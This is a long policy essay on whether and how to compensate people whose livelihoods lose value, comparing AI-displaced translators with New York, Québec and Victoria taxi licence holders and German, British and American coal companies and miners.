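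Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains that insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If Denise could have insured her skill and chose not to, her loss would result from her choice. But no insurer offered such a policy. For cases like this, Dworkin proposed a hypothetical insurance market. Officials estimate what cover people would have bought if they had not known who would suffer the loss. They charge everyone the premium for the average policy through taxes and pay its benefit to those who suffer the loss.

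A translator who trained in 2005 took some risk. She knew that pay can fall in any career, and computers could already produce rough translations. But Google Translate launched only in 2006, and its early versions made mistakes that no law firm would have accepted in a contract. She could have foreseen a slow decline in rates, but not that AI would halve them. She also could not have avoided the danger by choosing more carefully, since bookkeeping and programming carried the same hidden risk. Most of her loss is therefore brute luck.

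A student who began the same degree in 2025 is closer to a gambler, because ChatGPT had been public for more than two years and agencies were already cutting their rates. Michelman discussed a similar buyer, who acquires scenic land beside a highway while the public is debating a ban on building there. The price already reflects the possible ban, so if the ban comes, the buyer has no more claim to compensation than the holder of a losing sweepstakes ticket.

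The comparison is imperfect, because universities did not cut their fees to match the risk. The student may also have a claim to compensation for any loss beyond what the warnings covered. If she could reasonably expect $50,000 a year in 2025 and now earns $45,000, her unexpected loss is $5,000 a year, not $25,000.

Michelman also saw that officials could abuse warnings. A highway planner might spend ten years reminding landowners of a proposed road so that nobody builds there and the government can buy the land cheaply. Warnings about AI raise a similar problem because they cover nearly all office work. A student who chooses accountancy over translation has received much the same warning about both, and it is hard to blame her for ignoring a warning that offered no safer choice.

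Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, goes further and argues that nobody should be held responsible for their luck. Two students may start the same course in 2025, knowing the same facts, and only one may find steady work. Because they made the same choice, that choice cannot justify one being much poorer than the other. Fleurbaey accepts that the best policies may sometimes resemble those based on option luck. For example, a legislature might give the unlucky student less help than Denise because generous help would encourage others to take the same risk.

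The 2023 edition of the Pomona notes raises two objections to hypothetical insurance, that nobody chose the policy and that the average policy may not pay enough to meet a person's needs. The scheme is therefore better understood as a way to estimate a reasonable payment than as a contract. For example, the average person might want $15,000 a year if her occupation collapsed. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, the fair premium is $750 a year, and Denise would receive $15,000 of the $25,000 she loses each year.

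Someone who did not know her future occupation would have no reason to insure only against AI, because she would want the same payment if imports or a change in fashion ended her trade. The luck argument therefore supports partial compensation whatever the cause of the loss.

### Workers who trained the machines

Translators also have a claim as contributors, because AI companies trained their systems on human translations. If people who profit from others' work should share the profit, the companies owe the translators something.

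AI translation systems depend on the files of translators as a group, though they could do without any one translator's. Translators therefore have a stronger claim to compensation as a group than as individuals. A collective fund could pay them, as music royalty societies distribute fees for songs.

The payments would be small. At 12 cents a word, Denise's old agency income came from about half a million words a year, or ten million over twenty years. If AI companies divided a $1 billion fund evenly over ten trillion words of training text, her share would be $1,000. Giving translations more weight than ordinary web pages would raise the amount, but it would still not depend on what she has lost.

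The fund would also pay the wrong people if its purpose is to help workers whose skills have lost their value. It would pay retired translators, the heirs of dead translators, and programmers who published code online and still earn high salaries. Many recipients would live abroad. The fund would pay nothing to a young graduate who never worked as a translator, or to a receptionist whose employer replaced her with a system trained on other people's conversations. The contribution argument still supports licence fees, which Denise could claim even if her income had risen.

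### Why AI's victims in particular?

A steelworker whose plant closes because of imports may lose as much as Denise and have fewer other prospects. The government would find it hard to explain to him why it compensates her but not him.

Goodin found no principle that limits compensation to harms with particular causes. In his account, courts first made wrongdoers pay for the harm they did because it was clear who should pay. Compensation schemes for workplace accidents followed once insurance could spread the cost among employers. People injured in other ways were no less deserving, but it was harder to decide who should pay them.

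One reason to treat some victims differently is that somebody has wronged them. Osben (2022), in *Rectification Versus Aid*, discusses long-term British residents whom the government detained or deported, and distinguishes compensating people for such wrongs from helping people whose lives are going badly. Denise cannot use this distinction to claim priority over the steelworker, because her agencies did nothing wrong by buying cheaper translations, and any wrong she suffered as a contributor did not cause her loss.

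AI may destroy skills faster than trade did, which would make each loss harder to recover from, but that would be a reason to compensate all sudden, large losses, including the steelworker's. A legislature may have practical reasons to start with AI, such as a tax on software companies that can fund the scheme, but these would not justify leaving others out permanently. A scheme for translators alone might even raise demoralization costs, because steelworkers would see that the government had the money and chose not to help them.

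### Paying most to those who earned most

The radiologist's income falls from $500,000 to $200,000, so full compensation would come to about $4.5 million over twenty years, twelve times what Denise would receive. The cook would get nothing and help pay for both.

Governments already accept part of this argument. Goodin points out that unemployment and accident benefits usually rise with previous earnings and in some schemes replace up to 90 per cent of them. High earners also make plans based on their pay, such as taking out a large mortgage. But they usually pay higher contributions for these benefits, whereas the radiologist would have paid no premium for cover against AI.

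Goodin sees a great difference between being unable to plan at all and being unable to carry out plans for a luxurious life. In the same collection, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies that he gives reliance too large a role in justifying compensation, which in her view is also justified because it meets basic needs. Before deposit insurance, savers had no particularly good reason to trust that their bank would survive, and an employee of a struggling firm had no reason to count on a steady job. Governments were still right to protect them, because people need an income to live on and some security to make plans. On either view, the claim to compensation weakens as income rises. If a scheme paid half of lost earnings, capped at $15,000 a year, Denise would receive $12,500 and the radiologist $15,000.

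The best defence of full payment is that people should not lose legal protection because they are rich. Anderson makes this point about wrongs, arguing that a poor driver who damages a rich man's car still owes him for the repair because the law treats both as equals. The point would matter if the state had unlawfully taken something from the radiologist, but it has much less force when the state pays voluntarily.

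### Earlier generations received nothing

Some people argue that it would be unfair to compensate workers displaced by AI because typesetters, telephone operators and handloom weavers mostly bore their losses without compensation. Taken literally, this argument would rule out every new benefit. Wisconsin passed the first American unemployment insurance law in 1932 and paid the first benefits in 1936. People who had lost their jobs in 1931 could have made the same complaint, but it would have been a bad reason to deny benefits to later workers.

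A better version of the objection is that Denise has already benefited from other workers' losses. She has worn cheap clothes all her life because machines replaced weavers, so on this view it is fair that she now bears a loss herself. But her neighbours wear cheap clothes too, and most of them have not lost a third of their income. If everyone has benefited from earlier losses, everyone has a reason to contribute when new ones occur.

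Adler (2003), in *Legal Transitions*, suggests comparing whole lives instead of single events. Someone who loses from one change may gain from another, so compensating each loss separately may do less for equality than a good general system of taxes and benefits. Denise might have inherited a house that has tripled in value. If fairness means giving her an equal chance of a good life, her translation income is only one of the things that matter.

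### How much fairness requires

| Argument | Who has a claim | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Demoralization | People with large losses that officials can verify cheaply | A modest standard payment |
| Reliance | People the state encouraged to train, above all those it required to | Some or all of their unrecovered training costs |
| Winners should pay | People with large losses from a change that benefits others | A charge on the winners, with no fixed amount |
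| Luck | People whose occupation collapsed without fair warning, whatever the cause | Partial cover, like an average insurance policy |
| Contribution | People whose work trained the systems | A licence fee unrelated to their loss |
| Need | Anyone without enough to live on | Enough to fill the gap |

None of these arguments convincingly supports paying Denise the full $372,000, which would guarantee her income against risks her neighbours bear themselves. The reliance and luck arguments do support a partial payment, even if she has savings, because she lost something she had good reason to count on.

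The argument from need supports helping more people. Goodin argues that people who do not know where their next meal will come from can think of little else, so they cannot make plans. Need may be the only strong claim that the young graduate and the cook have. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, proposes spending money raised from AI on needs of this kind. He opposes equal payments to everyone because they spread the money too thinly. He would instead fund new jobs in care and education, higher support for low-paid workers, and wage insurance or training for people who have lost their jobs.

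Help based on need can be unfair too. Suppose Denise and a colleague lost the same amount, but Denise had saved for years while the colleague spent everything. A strict test of need would pay only the colleague. Combining a small payment for lost training with help for anyone in hardship would reduce this unfairness. Denise would get back some of what she spent on her degree despite her savings, and the cook, who hadn't trained for anything, would get help with the rent.

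## Taxi medallions: who was paid when the licences lost their value

Taxi owners usually lost in court, but several governments paid them anyway. Thousands of owners had borrowed heavily to buy the right to do one job, and that right lost most of its value within a few years. New York, Québec and the Australian state of Victoria each chose a different basis for payment.

### How a licence comes to have a price

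A New York taxi medallion is a small metal plate that a car must carry to pick up passengers who hail it in the street. The city has limited the number of medallions since 1937. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024* gives the number as 13,587. According to a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, New York and Chicago, which limited taxi numbers, had about 230 to 250 taxis for every 100,000 residents, while Washington, which had no limit, had almost 900.

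Each taxi earns more when there are fewer of them, and buyers will pay for that extra income. In symbols,

price = R / (r + p)

where R is the extra income a year, r is the return that buyers could get elsewhere and p is the chance each year that the limit will end. If the limit adds $20,000 a year and buyers could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, a medallion is worth $400,000 to someone certain that the limit will last. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it will end, the medallion is worth $200,000.

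In 1994 the economists Richard Sansing and Peter VanDoren tested whether the price of New York medallions already reflected the risk that they would lose their value. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the income from leasing out a medallion for ever was worth $240,000, which implies about $12,000 a year, but medallions sold for only $100,000. The gap implies that buyers were allowing for a 7 per cent chance each year that the income would stop. Sansing and VanDoren concluded that fairness did not require compensation, because the low price had already rewarded owners for taking the risk. They added that investors could protect themselves by owning other assets, though a driver whose savings were all in one medallion could not.

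The economist Gordon Tullock described a further problem in 1975, which he called the transitional gains trap. When a limit on licences starts to raise prices, the people who already hold them make the gain. Later buyers pay full price for a licence and earn only an ordinary return, so ending the limit hurts people who never profited from it.

### New York's rise and fall

A medallion cost $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014, according to Schisgall's *'I Don't See No Future'* (2024). If buyers had allowed for the same risk as in 1994, a $1 million medallion would have had to earn $120,000 a year. But Brian Rosenthal's 2019 investigation for The New York Times found that drivers' incomes had barely changed over those twelve years.

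Much of the rise in prices came from lending. Rosenthal found that some lenders had pushed up prices by financing purchases above the market rate. Many drivers took out three- or five-year loans that ended in one very large payment, which they expected to refinance. As prices rose, they also borrowed more against their medallions to buy a house or pay for their children's education. Some of the debt that the city later helped to cancel had therefore not been used to buy medallions.

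The city also profited, by auctioning new medallions several times between 1996 and 2014 and taxing private sales. Rosenthal put its total revenue at more than $855 million and found that officials had advertised medallions as a better investment than the stock market. In 2020 the state's attorney general accused the city of misleading buyers and demanded $810 million on their behalf.

Uber began operating in New York in 2011. The city limited the number of yellow cabs but did not limit the apps' cars until 2018, when New York had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles. The price of a medallion fell to about $200,000 within a few years of its peak. Industry veterans told Schisgall that the bubble would have burst even without the apps, so a payment based on the 2014 price would have compensated owners for losses caused by a lending boom as well as by new competition.

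Lorenzo Ponce bought a New York taxi medallion for $550,000 in 2009, putting in $100,000 of his own money. Fifteen years later he was 60, drove seven days a week and still owed more than $400,000. The 3,000 drivers the city hoped to help owed an average of $550,000 (Matthews, 2022, *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers*). Several drivers took their own lives in 2018, and taxis then lost most of their remaining passengers in the pandemic.

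### How New York paid

In November 2020 New York City's comptroller, its chief financial officer, backed a proposal from the drivers' union, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance. *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* explains that the city would guarantee medallion owners' loans. If an owner stopped paying, the city would take over the medallion and could sell it to recover some of the cost.

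Mayor Bill de Blasio chose a different plan in March 2021, the $65 million Medallion Relief Program. It offered each owner $20,000 towards a restructured loan and up to $9,000 towards monthly payments. The program did not require lenders to reduce the debt by any particular amount. The union argued that $29,000 would not persuade them to cut debts of half a million dollars.

Drivers camped outside City Hall for more than a month. On 20 October 2021 about a dozen of them began a hunger strike, the Astoria Post reported, together with Zohran Mamdani, then a state assembly member and now the mayor. They ended it after fifteen days, when the city and Marblegate Asset Management, the largest holder of medallion loans, agreed to new terms:

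- The lender would cut each loan to $200,000.
- The city would pay $30,000 of that, leaving the owner with a debt of $170,000.
- The city would guarantee the $170,000, so that an owner who defaulted would no longer risk losing a house.

The deal took another ten months to put into practice, and interest rates rose in the meantime. City & State (2021) reported a monthly payment of at most $1,122, which would repay $170,000 over twenty years at 5 per cent. The final terms ran for 25 years at just over 7 per cent, with monthly payments of up to $1,234. An owner who makes the maximum payment throughout will pay about $370,000 in total, instead of $269,000. The new payment was still much lower than the old average of $2,200 (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams, TLC, Senator Schumer Celebrates $350 Million in Debt Relief Delivered*, 2023).

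In February 2025 David Do, who then chaired the Taxi and Limousine Commission, told the city council that the two programmes had helped 2,034 owners with 2,367 medallions and cancelled $471 million of debt, $71 million under the first and $400 million under the second (citymeetings.nyc, *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program*, 2025). The city had spent $65.7 million on grants and set aside $50 million for defaults. If it uses the whole reserve, it will have paid about $57,000 per owner and cancelled about four dollars of debt for each public dollar.

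That ratio makes the scheme look better than it was, because lenders could not have collected most of the debt they cancelled. One lender offered Dorothy LeConte, who had driven a taxi for more than 35 years, her medallion for $130,000 in cash. If that was roughly the market price, a lender that repossessed a medallion would have recovered about that much, plus whatever it could get from the owner's other property. Under the city's deal, it received $30,000 at once and a guaranteed loan of $170,000. The deal relieved drivers of debts they could not pay, but it also gave lenders more than many of their loans were worth.

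By February 2025, payments on 419 of the medallions in the second programme were at least ninety days late. Do said the city had always expected some owners to walk away once it guaranteed the loans. Walking away because of the guarantee is moral hazard, but an owner whose medallion is worth less than the loan may also be unable to keep paying. Repaying $170,000 on each of the 419 would cost the city $71 million, more than the reserve. If it could resell each medallion for $130,000, it would lose about $17 million.

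### Owners whose lenders refused

The city could not force lenders to take part. Schisgall describes one firm, OSK, which held the loans on about a tenth of New York's active taxis. In March 2022 it promised to join, but two months later it sued the union, and it then stayed out. The City reported that OSK's agents were still repossessing medallions after the November deal. The manager of another lender, S & R Medallion, objected to waiting 25 years for the money.

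Lenders had the least reason to accept the city's terms when their borrowers were still paying. Dawood Mian, who runs a blog about the taxi industry, asked why a firm collecting $3,000 a month from each of 200 drivers would accept them. Drivers who worked seven days a week to avoid default could therefore miss out, while those who had already stopped paying were easier to help.

In May 2025 the union's director, Bhairavi Desai, told the council that 200 to 215 loans remained (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance*, 2025). Some lenders would have settled for $200,000 in cash. The union had been trying to borrow $170,000 for each driver and add the city's $30,000, but the programme closed in December 2024, before the union could raise the money. More than 200 drivers were still waiting in January 2026, according to Bhat's *Zohran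 Mamdani's Taxi Agenda Pulls Up to City Hall* (2026). Some of them may yet get help, because the city has since adopted a new rule on the programme, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Relief Penalty Reduction and MRP* (2026), which took effect on 28 November 2026.

Owners without debts got nothing from New York because they had no loans for lenders to reduce. Someone who bought a medallion in the 1980s, paid off the loan and planned to sell it to fund their retirement lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

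### Refunds in Québec and flat sums in Victoria

Québec paid owners whether or not they had debts. In September 2017 the minister responsible accepted that the government should compensate permit holders for the value their permits had lost. The province paid a first C$250 million in March 2018, based partly on that loss. After abolishing the permits in 2019, it based further payments on what each holder had paid for their permit, without adjusting for inflation.

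Compensation for Quebec's taxi permit holders totalled about C$874 million. Figures from Trudel Johnston & Lespérance, the holders' lawyers, imply about 7,500 permits, so the average payment was roughly C$116,000, or 72 per cent of a permit's average value before Uber. Permits in the Montréal area had sold for more than C$200,000, according to Global News' *Judge orders Quebec to pay over $144M to taxi permit holders*.

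Dama Metellus, who led the lawsuit over the permits, complained that people who had bought early "received less for exactly the same property". Many of them were older drivers who had counted on selling or leasing out their permits in retirement. The province could reply that they had paid less and had used their permits for longer. The refund was generous to them in one respect, because it took nothing off for years of use. The same rule would give Denise the full $90,000 for her degree, not the $45,000 she has yet to earn back.

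When Victoria abolished its limit on taxi licences in 2017, it paid owners of Melbourne licences a fixed A$100,000 for the first one and A$50,000 for each of up to three more, with a separate fund for people in hardship. Officials needed to know who owned each licence, but not what it had cost or what the owner still owed. Licences had sold for around A$500,000 a few years earlier, so someone who had borrowed to buy one near the peak could receive the payment and still owe several times that amount.

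The table applies each basis to an invented licence that was worth $200,000 before the apps arrived.

| Basis of payment | Owner who paid $50,000 in 1985 and has no debt | Owner who paid $200,000 in 2013 and owes $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel any debt above $100,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Refund the purchase price | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Pay a fixed sum | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Pay the old market value | $200,000 | $200,000 |

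Debt relief gives the most help to the owners most likely to go bankrupt. A fixed sum is the easiest to administer, and paying the old market value costs the most. None of these schemes depended on the owner's income from driving, and some recipients did not drive at all.

### Drivers without a licence of their own

Drivers who leased taxis by the shift had not bought a medallion, so there was nothing to refund them for. The Taxi and Limousine Commission regulates more than 200,000 drivers, about a hundred for each owner that New York's programmes helped. Most of these drivers work for the apps, and many gained because they no longer needed a medallion or a lease to carry passengers.

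Drivers who stayed in traditional taxis did worse. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found that after Uber arrived in an American city, the hourly earnings of taxi drivers employed for wages fell by about 10 per cent relative to other cities. The number of taxi jobs did not fall, so the drivers, much like Denise, kept their work but earned less from it. Leasing probably softened the loss in New York, because owners had to charge drivers less for a shift when passengers became scarce.

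London's black-cab drivers lost the value of a skill. To pass the examinations for a licence, they must learn the Knowledge, which covers some 25,000 streets and the best routes between them and usually takes three or four years. The city does not limit the number of licences, and drivers cannot sell them. Satellite navigation let ride-hailing drivers find their way without this training. London had about 25,000 licensed black-cab drivers in 2014 and fewer than 18,000 a decade later. Transport for London, which licenses the drivers, has not paid anyone for the Knowledge, though it has paid up to £10,000 to owners who took old diesel cabs off the road, to reduce pollution.

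AI can reduce the advantage of experience further. Kyogo Kanazawa and colleagues studied Japanese taxi drivers who used an AI system that suggested where to look for passengers. Less skilled drivers spent less time with an empty taxi, but highly skilled drivers gained nothing, and the productivity gap between the two groups narrowed by 14 per cent. Experienced drivers lost part of the advantage they had from knowing, for example, which streets filled up when the theatres closed, but there was no market price by which to measure that loss.

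### A medallion and a degree bought on credit

Like many medallion owners, Denise borrowed to enter an occupation that new technology then made less valuable. But a government could pay taxi owners more easily than it could pay her, because a medallion differs from her degree.

The state limited the number of medallions by law, and almost all of their price came from that limit. Denise's skill was scarce because it took years to learn, so the government had no limit to relax. The radiologist's case is closer to the taxi owner's, because the state decides who may practise and federal limits on funding for hospital training posts have held down the number of specialists.

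Owners could also sell their medallions, and 936 still changed hands in 2024. These sales gave officials a market price from which to calculate the loss. Denise's loss has no market price and has to be estimated. A driver who sold in 2013 escaped the crash and passed the loss to the buyer. Denise could not have sold her training when she saw the first good translation software, so she needs protection more than the taxi owners did.

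New York could cancel $471 million of medallion debt for at most $116 million because private lenders were already facing large losses. The federal government, as the main lender to students, could cancel their loans without persuading anyone else, so no borrower would miss out because a lender refused. But it would give up whatever borrowers would otherwise have repaid, so cancelling $20,000 of debt for each of 500,000 graduates could cost up to $10 billion.

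New York had also sold medallions and told buyers they were a good investment, so the owners still had a moral argument for compensation after the courts rejected their legal one. Public universities charge for degrees too, but their students receive teaching in return. A medallion is a metal plate that cost the city almost nothing to make, so buyers at its auctions were paying for a privilege that depended on the city's future policy. If a state university had advertised a translation course with promises of secure, well-paid work, its students would have a similar but smaller complaint.

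Finally, officials had a list of the owners. New York knew who held each of its 13,587 medallions, and Québec had about 7,500 permits. No such list exists for skills. Some translators have no degree in translation, and some people with the degree have never worked as translators. The number of people to compensate matters as much as the records. Paying three million office workers New York's $57,000 a head would cost about $170 billion.

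These features did not guarantee payment, since Minneapolis and Milwaukee paid their licence owners nothing. New York's owners had large debts, a union with thousands of members and a city government that had taken part in the sales, but they received a workable offer only after the hunger strike.

A skill most clearly lacks two of the features that made payment practical, a market price and a list of owners. A government could build a partial list from student loan records, which show who borrowed, how much and for which course. The list would include the young graduate who never found a translation job, but not a self-taught translator or a London cab driver who learned the streets on a moped.

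## Coal: payments to companies and to miners

When a government closes a coal industry, companies lose power stations worth billions and workers lose well-paid jobs. Germany has compensated both groups for the same decision, which allows a comparison of what each lost and received.

### Why closure by law brings claims

A coal plant costs a lot to build and relatively little to run, so its owner keeps an old one going as long as electricity sales cover fuel, carbon permits, staff and repairs. If sales stop covering those costs before the end of the plant's expected life, the plant becomes a stranded asset. Cheap gas and wind power can cause this, as can a rise in the price of the permits that European power stations must buy for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The risk is greater with lignite, a soft brown coal that holds too little energy per tonne to be worth moving far, so lignite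 plants stand beside their mines and neither can stay open without the other.

Nobody compensates coal companies when gas gets cheaper. But when a legislature sets a closing date, it interferes with the property of particular companies, which can sue in a constitutional court. Foreign investors may also have a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Researchers in Sweden and Austria found that more than half of national plans to phase out coal include compensation, worth about $200 billion in total, according to Windkraft-Journal.

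Governments do not always compensate companies for coal bans. In 2019 the Netherlands banned coal power from 2030, and the German companies RWE and Uniper demanded compensation. According to SOMO's *Research undermines billion euro “compensation” claims by German energy companies*, the two companies had been writing down the value of their Dutch plants for years before the ban. A Dutch court rejected their claims in 2022. The government did compensate the owner of one plant, Hemweg, which had to close without the long notice the others received.

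### The price of closing lignite

Germany's coal phase-out law of August 2020 requires all coal-fired power stations to close by the end of 2038. RWE, in the Rhineland, and LEAG, in the east, owned 90 per cent of the lignite capacity. The law promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, or €4.35 billion together. RWE's payment comes to about €295,000 per megawatt of capacity, or €347,000 for each of its 7,500 lignite jobs.

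The government based these sums mainly on the profits the companies would lose by closing their plants and on the cost of redesigning mines that would close early. RWE put its loss at €8.7 billion. Critics thought the payments far too high. Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch (2020), in *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants*, calculated that a rule-based payment would give LEAG about €1 billion less. They found that RWE would receive €0.9 billion less if redesigning its mines cost €1 billion, but that a redesign cost of €2 billion could justify the full €2.6 billion.

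Ember's *Germany’s flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021), which Greenpeace commissioned, examined the government's formula and questioned three of its assumptions:

- The government used electricity and carbon prices from 2017 to 2019. With prices from 2020, the total fell to €2.6 billion.
- It assumed that closing a plant early would save none of the fixed costs. Allowing for some savings cut the total to €2.1 billion.
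- It counted four to five years of lost profits. Counting three gave €2.8 billion.

Changing all three at once reduced the payment to €343 million, less than a tenth of the original.

The average German wholesale price of electricity then rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The government recalculated RWE's lost profits using market prices from around each plant's closing date and counting nothing after 2026. It estimated that eight units alone would have earned about €2.2 billion in present value, more than the €1.7 billion that RWE's instalments were worth. The critics had reasonable grounds for their figures in 2020, when the compensation looked excessive. A lump sum for Denise could also turn out to be less than her loss.

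European Union law restricts subsidies that favour particular companies, so the payments needed the European Commission's approval. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), adopted in December 2023, approved RWE's payment but rejected the company's argument that Germany owed it the money. The Commission concluded that German law would have allowed closure without compensation, because the state was restricting how RWE used its property, not acquiring it, and 14 of the 16 units would have recovered their building costs by the time they closed. The Commission also cited a 2009 German ruling against a farmer who had to meet stricter welfare rules for laying hens. The court held that owners have no right to stay under the old rules until their investments have paid off.

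Nuclear companies had a stronger claim than lignite companies because a statute had guaranteed only the nuclear companies a fixed remaining quantity of electricity to produce. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that they were entitled to compensation when a later law broke that guarantee.

Germany therefore paid RWE and LEAG for signing contracts, not to settle a legal debt. The contracts fixed the closing dates and waived the companies' right to sue in German courts or before international tribunals. According to the campaign group PowerShift (2022), the government admitted that this waiver partly explained the size of the payments. Lexxion's *The European Commission's opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case* defends the arrangement as a settlement and argues that the Commission underestimated the risk of losing in court. In 2022 RWE agreed to close its last three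 large units in 2030 instead of 2038 without extra payment, although two older units could run fifteen months longer.

The Commission approved LEAG's payment only in November 2025, after Germany revised the terms. Under an outline agreed in 2024, about €1.2 billion covers mine restoration and support for employees, according to World Energy. The remaining €550 million or so is for lost profits, which officials will calculate by formula as each plant closes. This reduces the risk of paying LEAG for profits it would never have made.

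### Auctions for hard-coal plants

Germany used auctions to close its hard-coal plants, which burn mostly imported fuel. A company knows better than the government how much its plant is likely to earn, and an auction gives it a reason to reveal roughly how much. Each company bid the amount per megawatt it would accept to close its plant. The regulator ranked the bids by their cost per tonne of carbon dioxide saved, accepted the cheapest until it had enough capacity, and paid each winner what it had bid.

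A company that asked for too much risked losing to a rival. It could bid again, but the maximum price fell over time. From 2027 the government can order the remaining plants to close without paying their owners, and this threat encouraged companies to bid early.

In the first round, in 2020, companies offered more capacity than the government wanted. It bought about 4,800 megawatts for €317 million, an average of €66,000 per megawatt against a maximum of €165,000. One winner was Hamburg's Moorburg plant, which had opened only in 2015. The third round attracted too few bids to make companies compete on price, and some received the full maximum of €155,000 per megawatt.

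RWE received about four and a half times as much per megawatt as the winners of the first round. The comparison is rough, because lignite is cheaper to burn and RWE's payment also covered its mines. Germany decided against auctions for lignite because each plant's closure had to fit the plans for its mine and two companies could hardly compete.

### The allowance for older workers

A separate payment, the adjustment allowance, is available to workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs in lignite mining or coal-fired power stations because of the phase-out. They can draw it for up to five years, until their state pension starts, and the government covers the deductions that normally reduce an early pension. The budget is about €5 billion for up to 40,000 workers, or about €125,000 each.

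*The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2021) estimates what lignite miners stood to lose. The economists used the social security records of nearly 147,000 people who had worked in lignite mining or its services for at least six months between 1975 and 2017. They looked at how often these people lost jobs, how long they searched for new ones and what they then earned, and calculated the expected future income of someone with a coal job and of someone who had just lost one.

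The average loss was €155,283, or 5.8 years' pay. Miners who found work after a spell of unemployment earned 27 per cent less than before, but insecurity was the larger problem. At the recorded rates, a coal worker would lose a job once every 37 years, and a worker elsewhere more than once every seven. If the new jobs had been as secure as coal jobs, the loss would have been 58 per cent smaller. If they had also paid as well, the loss would have been only €3,411, from the time out of work.

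Men aged 31 to 49 lost the most, about €338,000 on average, compared with €198,000 for those over 50 and €148,000 for those under 31. These averages give equal weight to groups of different sizes, so they cannot be compared directly with the €155,283. They still show that if the allowance is meant to compensate for the largest losses, it goes to the wrong age group, since a miner of Denise's age gets nothing from it.

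The table compares the payments with different estimates of the loss.

| Payment | Estimated loss | Paid per euro lost |
|---|---|---|
| RWE, €1.7 billion in present value | €2.2 billion, lost profits of eight units up to 2026 | about €0.80 |
| RWE, €2.6 billion as paid | €8.7 billion, the company's own figure | €0.30 |
| Lignite miners, €1.6 billion of the allowance budget | €1.45 billion, all miners' losses if mining ends in 2038 | €1.11 |

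Miners seem to have done better than RWE, but much of their allowance replaced money that companies would otherwise have spent. *Braunkohleunternehmen profitieren vom Frühverrentungsprogramm* (2019), from the Berlin climate research institute MCC, estimated that lignite companies would have spent €1.7 billion on their own early-retirement schemes by 2038, and that a public scheme like the one then under discussion would cost €2.8 billion and relieve them of that expense. If the same share of the final €1.6 billion replaced company money, workers gained about €0.6 billion, or 44 cents per euro lost. The environmental lawyers at ClientEarth complained to the European Commission that Germany was paying staff costs twice, through the allowance and through the companies' compensation.

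Haywood and colleagues proposed wage insurance instead. For five years, the state would cover the whole fall in pay for any miner under 60 who moved to a job outside coal. They estimated that this would cost about €615 million for some 4,800 people and cut miners' total losses by more than 90 per cent if mining ended in 2030. The 90 per cent figure is too optimistic, because they assumed that anyone who moved lost nothing. Insecurity was the largest part of the loss, and five years of extra pay would not make the new job more secure. The proposal would still help the mid-career miners whom the allowance leaves out.

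### What happened to British and American miners

Britain closed most of its coal industry much faster. It had about 170 pits when the miners' strike began in 1984 and fewer than twenty when the government privatised the industry ten years later. The state owned the pits, so there were no companies to compensate. It offered miners redundancy payments, which in 1984 reached £1,000 per year of service for men under 50.

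Juan-Pablo Rud, Michael Simmons, Gerhard Toews and Fernando Aragon followed British miners through long-running pay records and compared them with similar workers who had not lost their jobs. In the year after losing their jobs, the miners earned 80 to 90 per cent less than the comparison group. Those who found work earned about 40 per cent less an hour. The gap remained fifteen years later, and the total loss was four to six years' pay. A man with twenty years' service who left with £20,000 received perhaps two years' pay, so even a fairly generous lump sum covered at most half of the loss.

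The British and German estimates are close, although the British one is based on what happened after mass closures and the German one is a forecast from ordinary job losses in a slowly shrinking industry. A sudden closure could leave German miners worse off than forecast, because thousands would be looking for work in the same towns at the same time.

Displaced miners in Appalachia, a coal region in the eastern United States, have received little direct support. Cheap natural gas caused most of coal's decline after 2011, so companies had no government decision to blame, and the federal government made no general payment to miners who lost their jobs. It gave grants to local development projects, and in 2019 Congress rescued the union's failing pension fund, which helped miners who had already retired.

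Jonathan Colmer, Eleanor Krause, Eva Lyubich and John Voorheis used administrative records to study coal workers across the United States. Between 2012 and 2019, those most exposed to coal's decline lost earnings worth 1.6 years of their previous pay, compared with similar workers who were less exposed. They spent less time in work and earned about 17 per cent less a year. Moving to another area did not significantly reduce the loss. The total loss is smaller than in Britain partly because it covers only eight years and partly because many of the workers kept their jobs.

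A government that refuses to compensate displaced miners may end up supporting them through disability benefits instead. Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders found that spending on these benefits rose in the coal counties of Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia when coal employment collapsed in the 1980s. People generally lose the benefits if they go back to work, so this is an expensive way to support a 45-year-old who could still have a second career.

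Other people in coal regions also lose their jobs, and neither miners' allowances nor payments to mine owners reach them. Black, Sanders and Terra McKinnish estimated that for every ten coal jobs Appalachia lost in the bust, it also lost about three and a half in local shops, building firms and services. *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026) puts the number of jobs that depend indirectly on coal in the European Union at 30 to 60 per cent of the number of coal jobs.

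### Did anyone stay in coal for the money?

Companies that expect a payment for closing have a reason to keep a failing plant open until they are paid, which is a form of moral hazard. Two small local energy firms told the European Commission that the promise of money had led RWE and LEAG to keep plants in Germany open longer. RWE replied that it closed its plants early only because of the contract, and would otherwise have burned lignite until the middle of the century.

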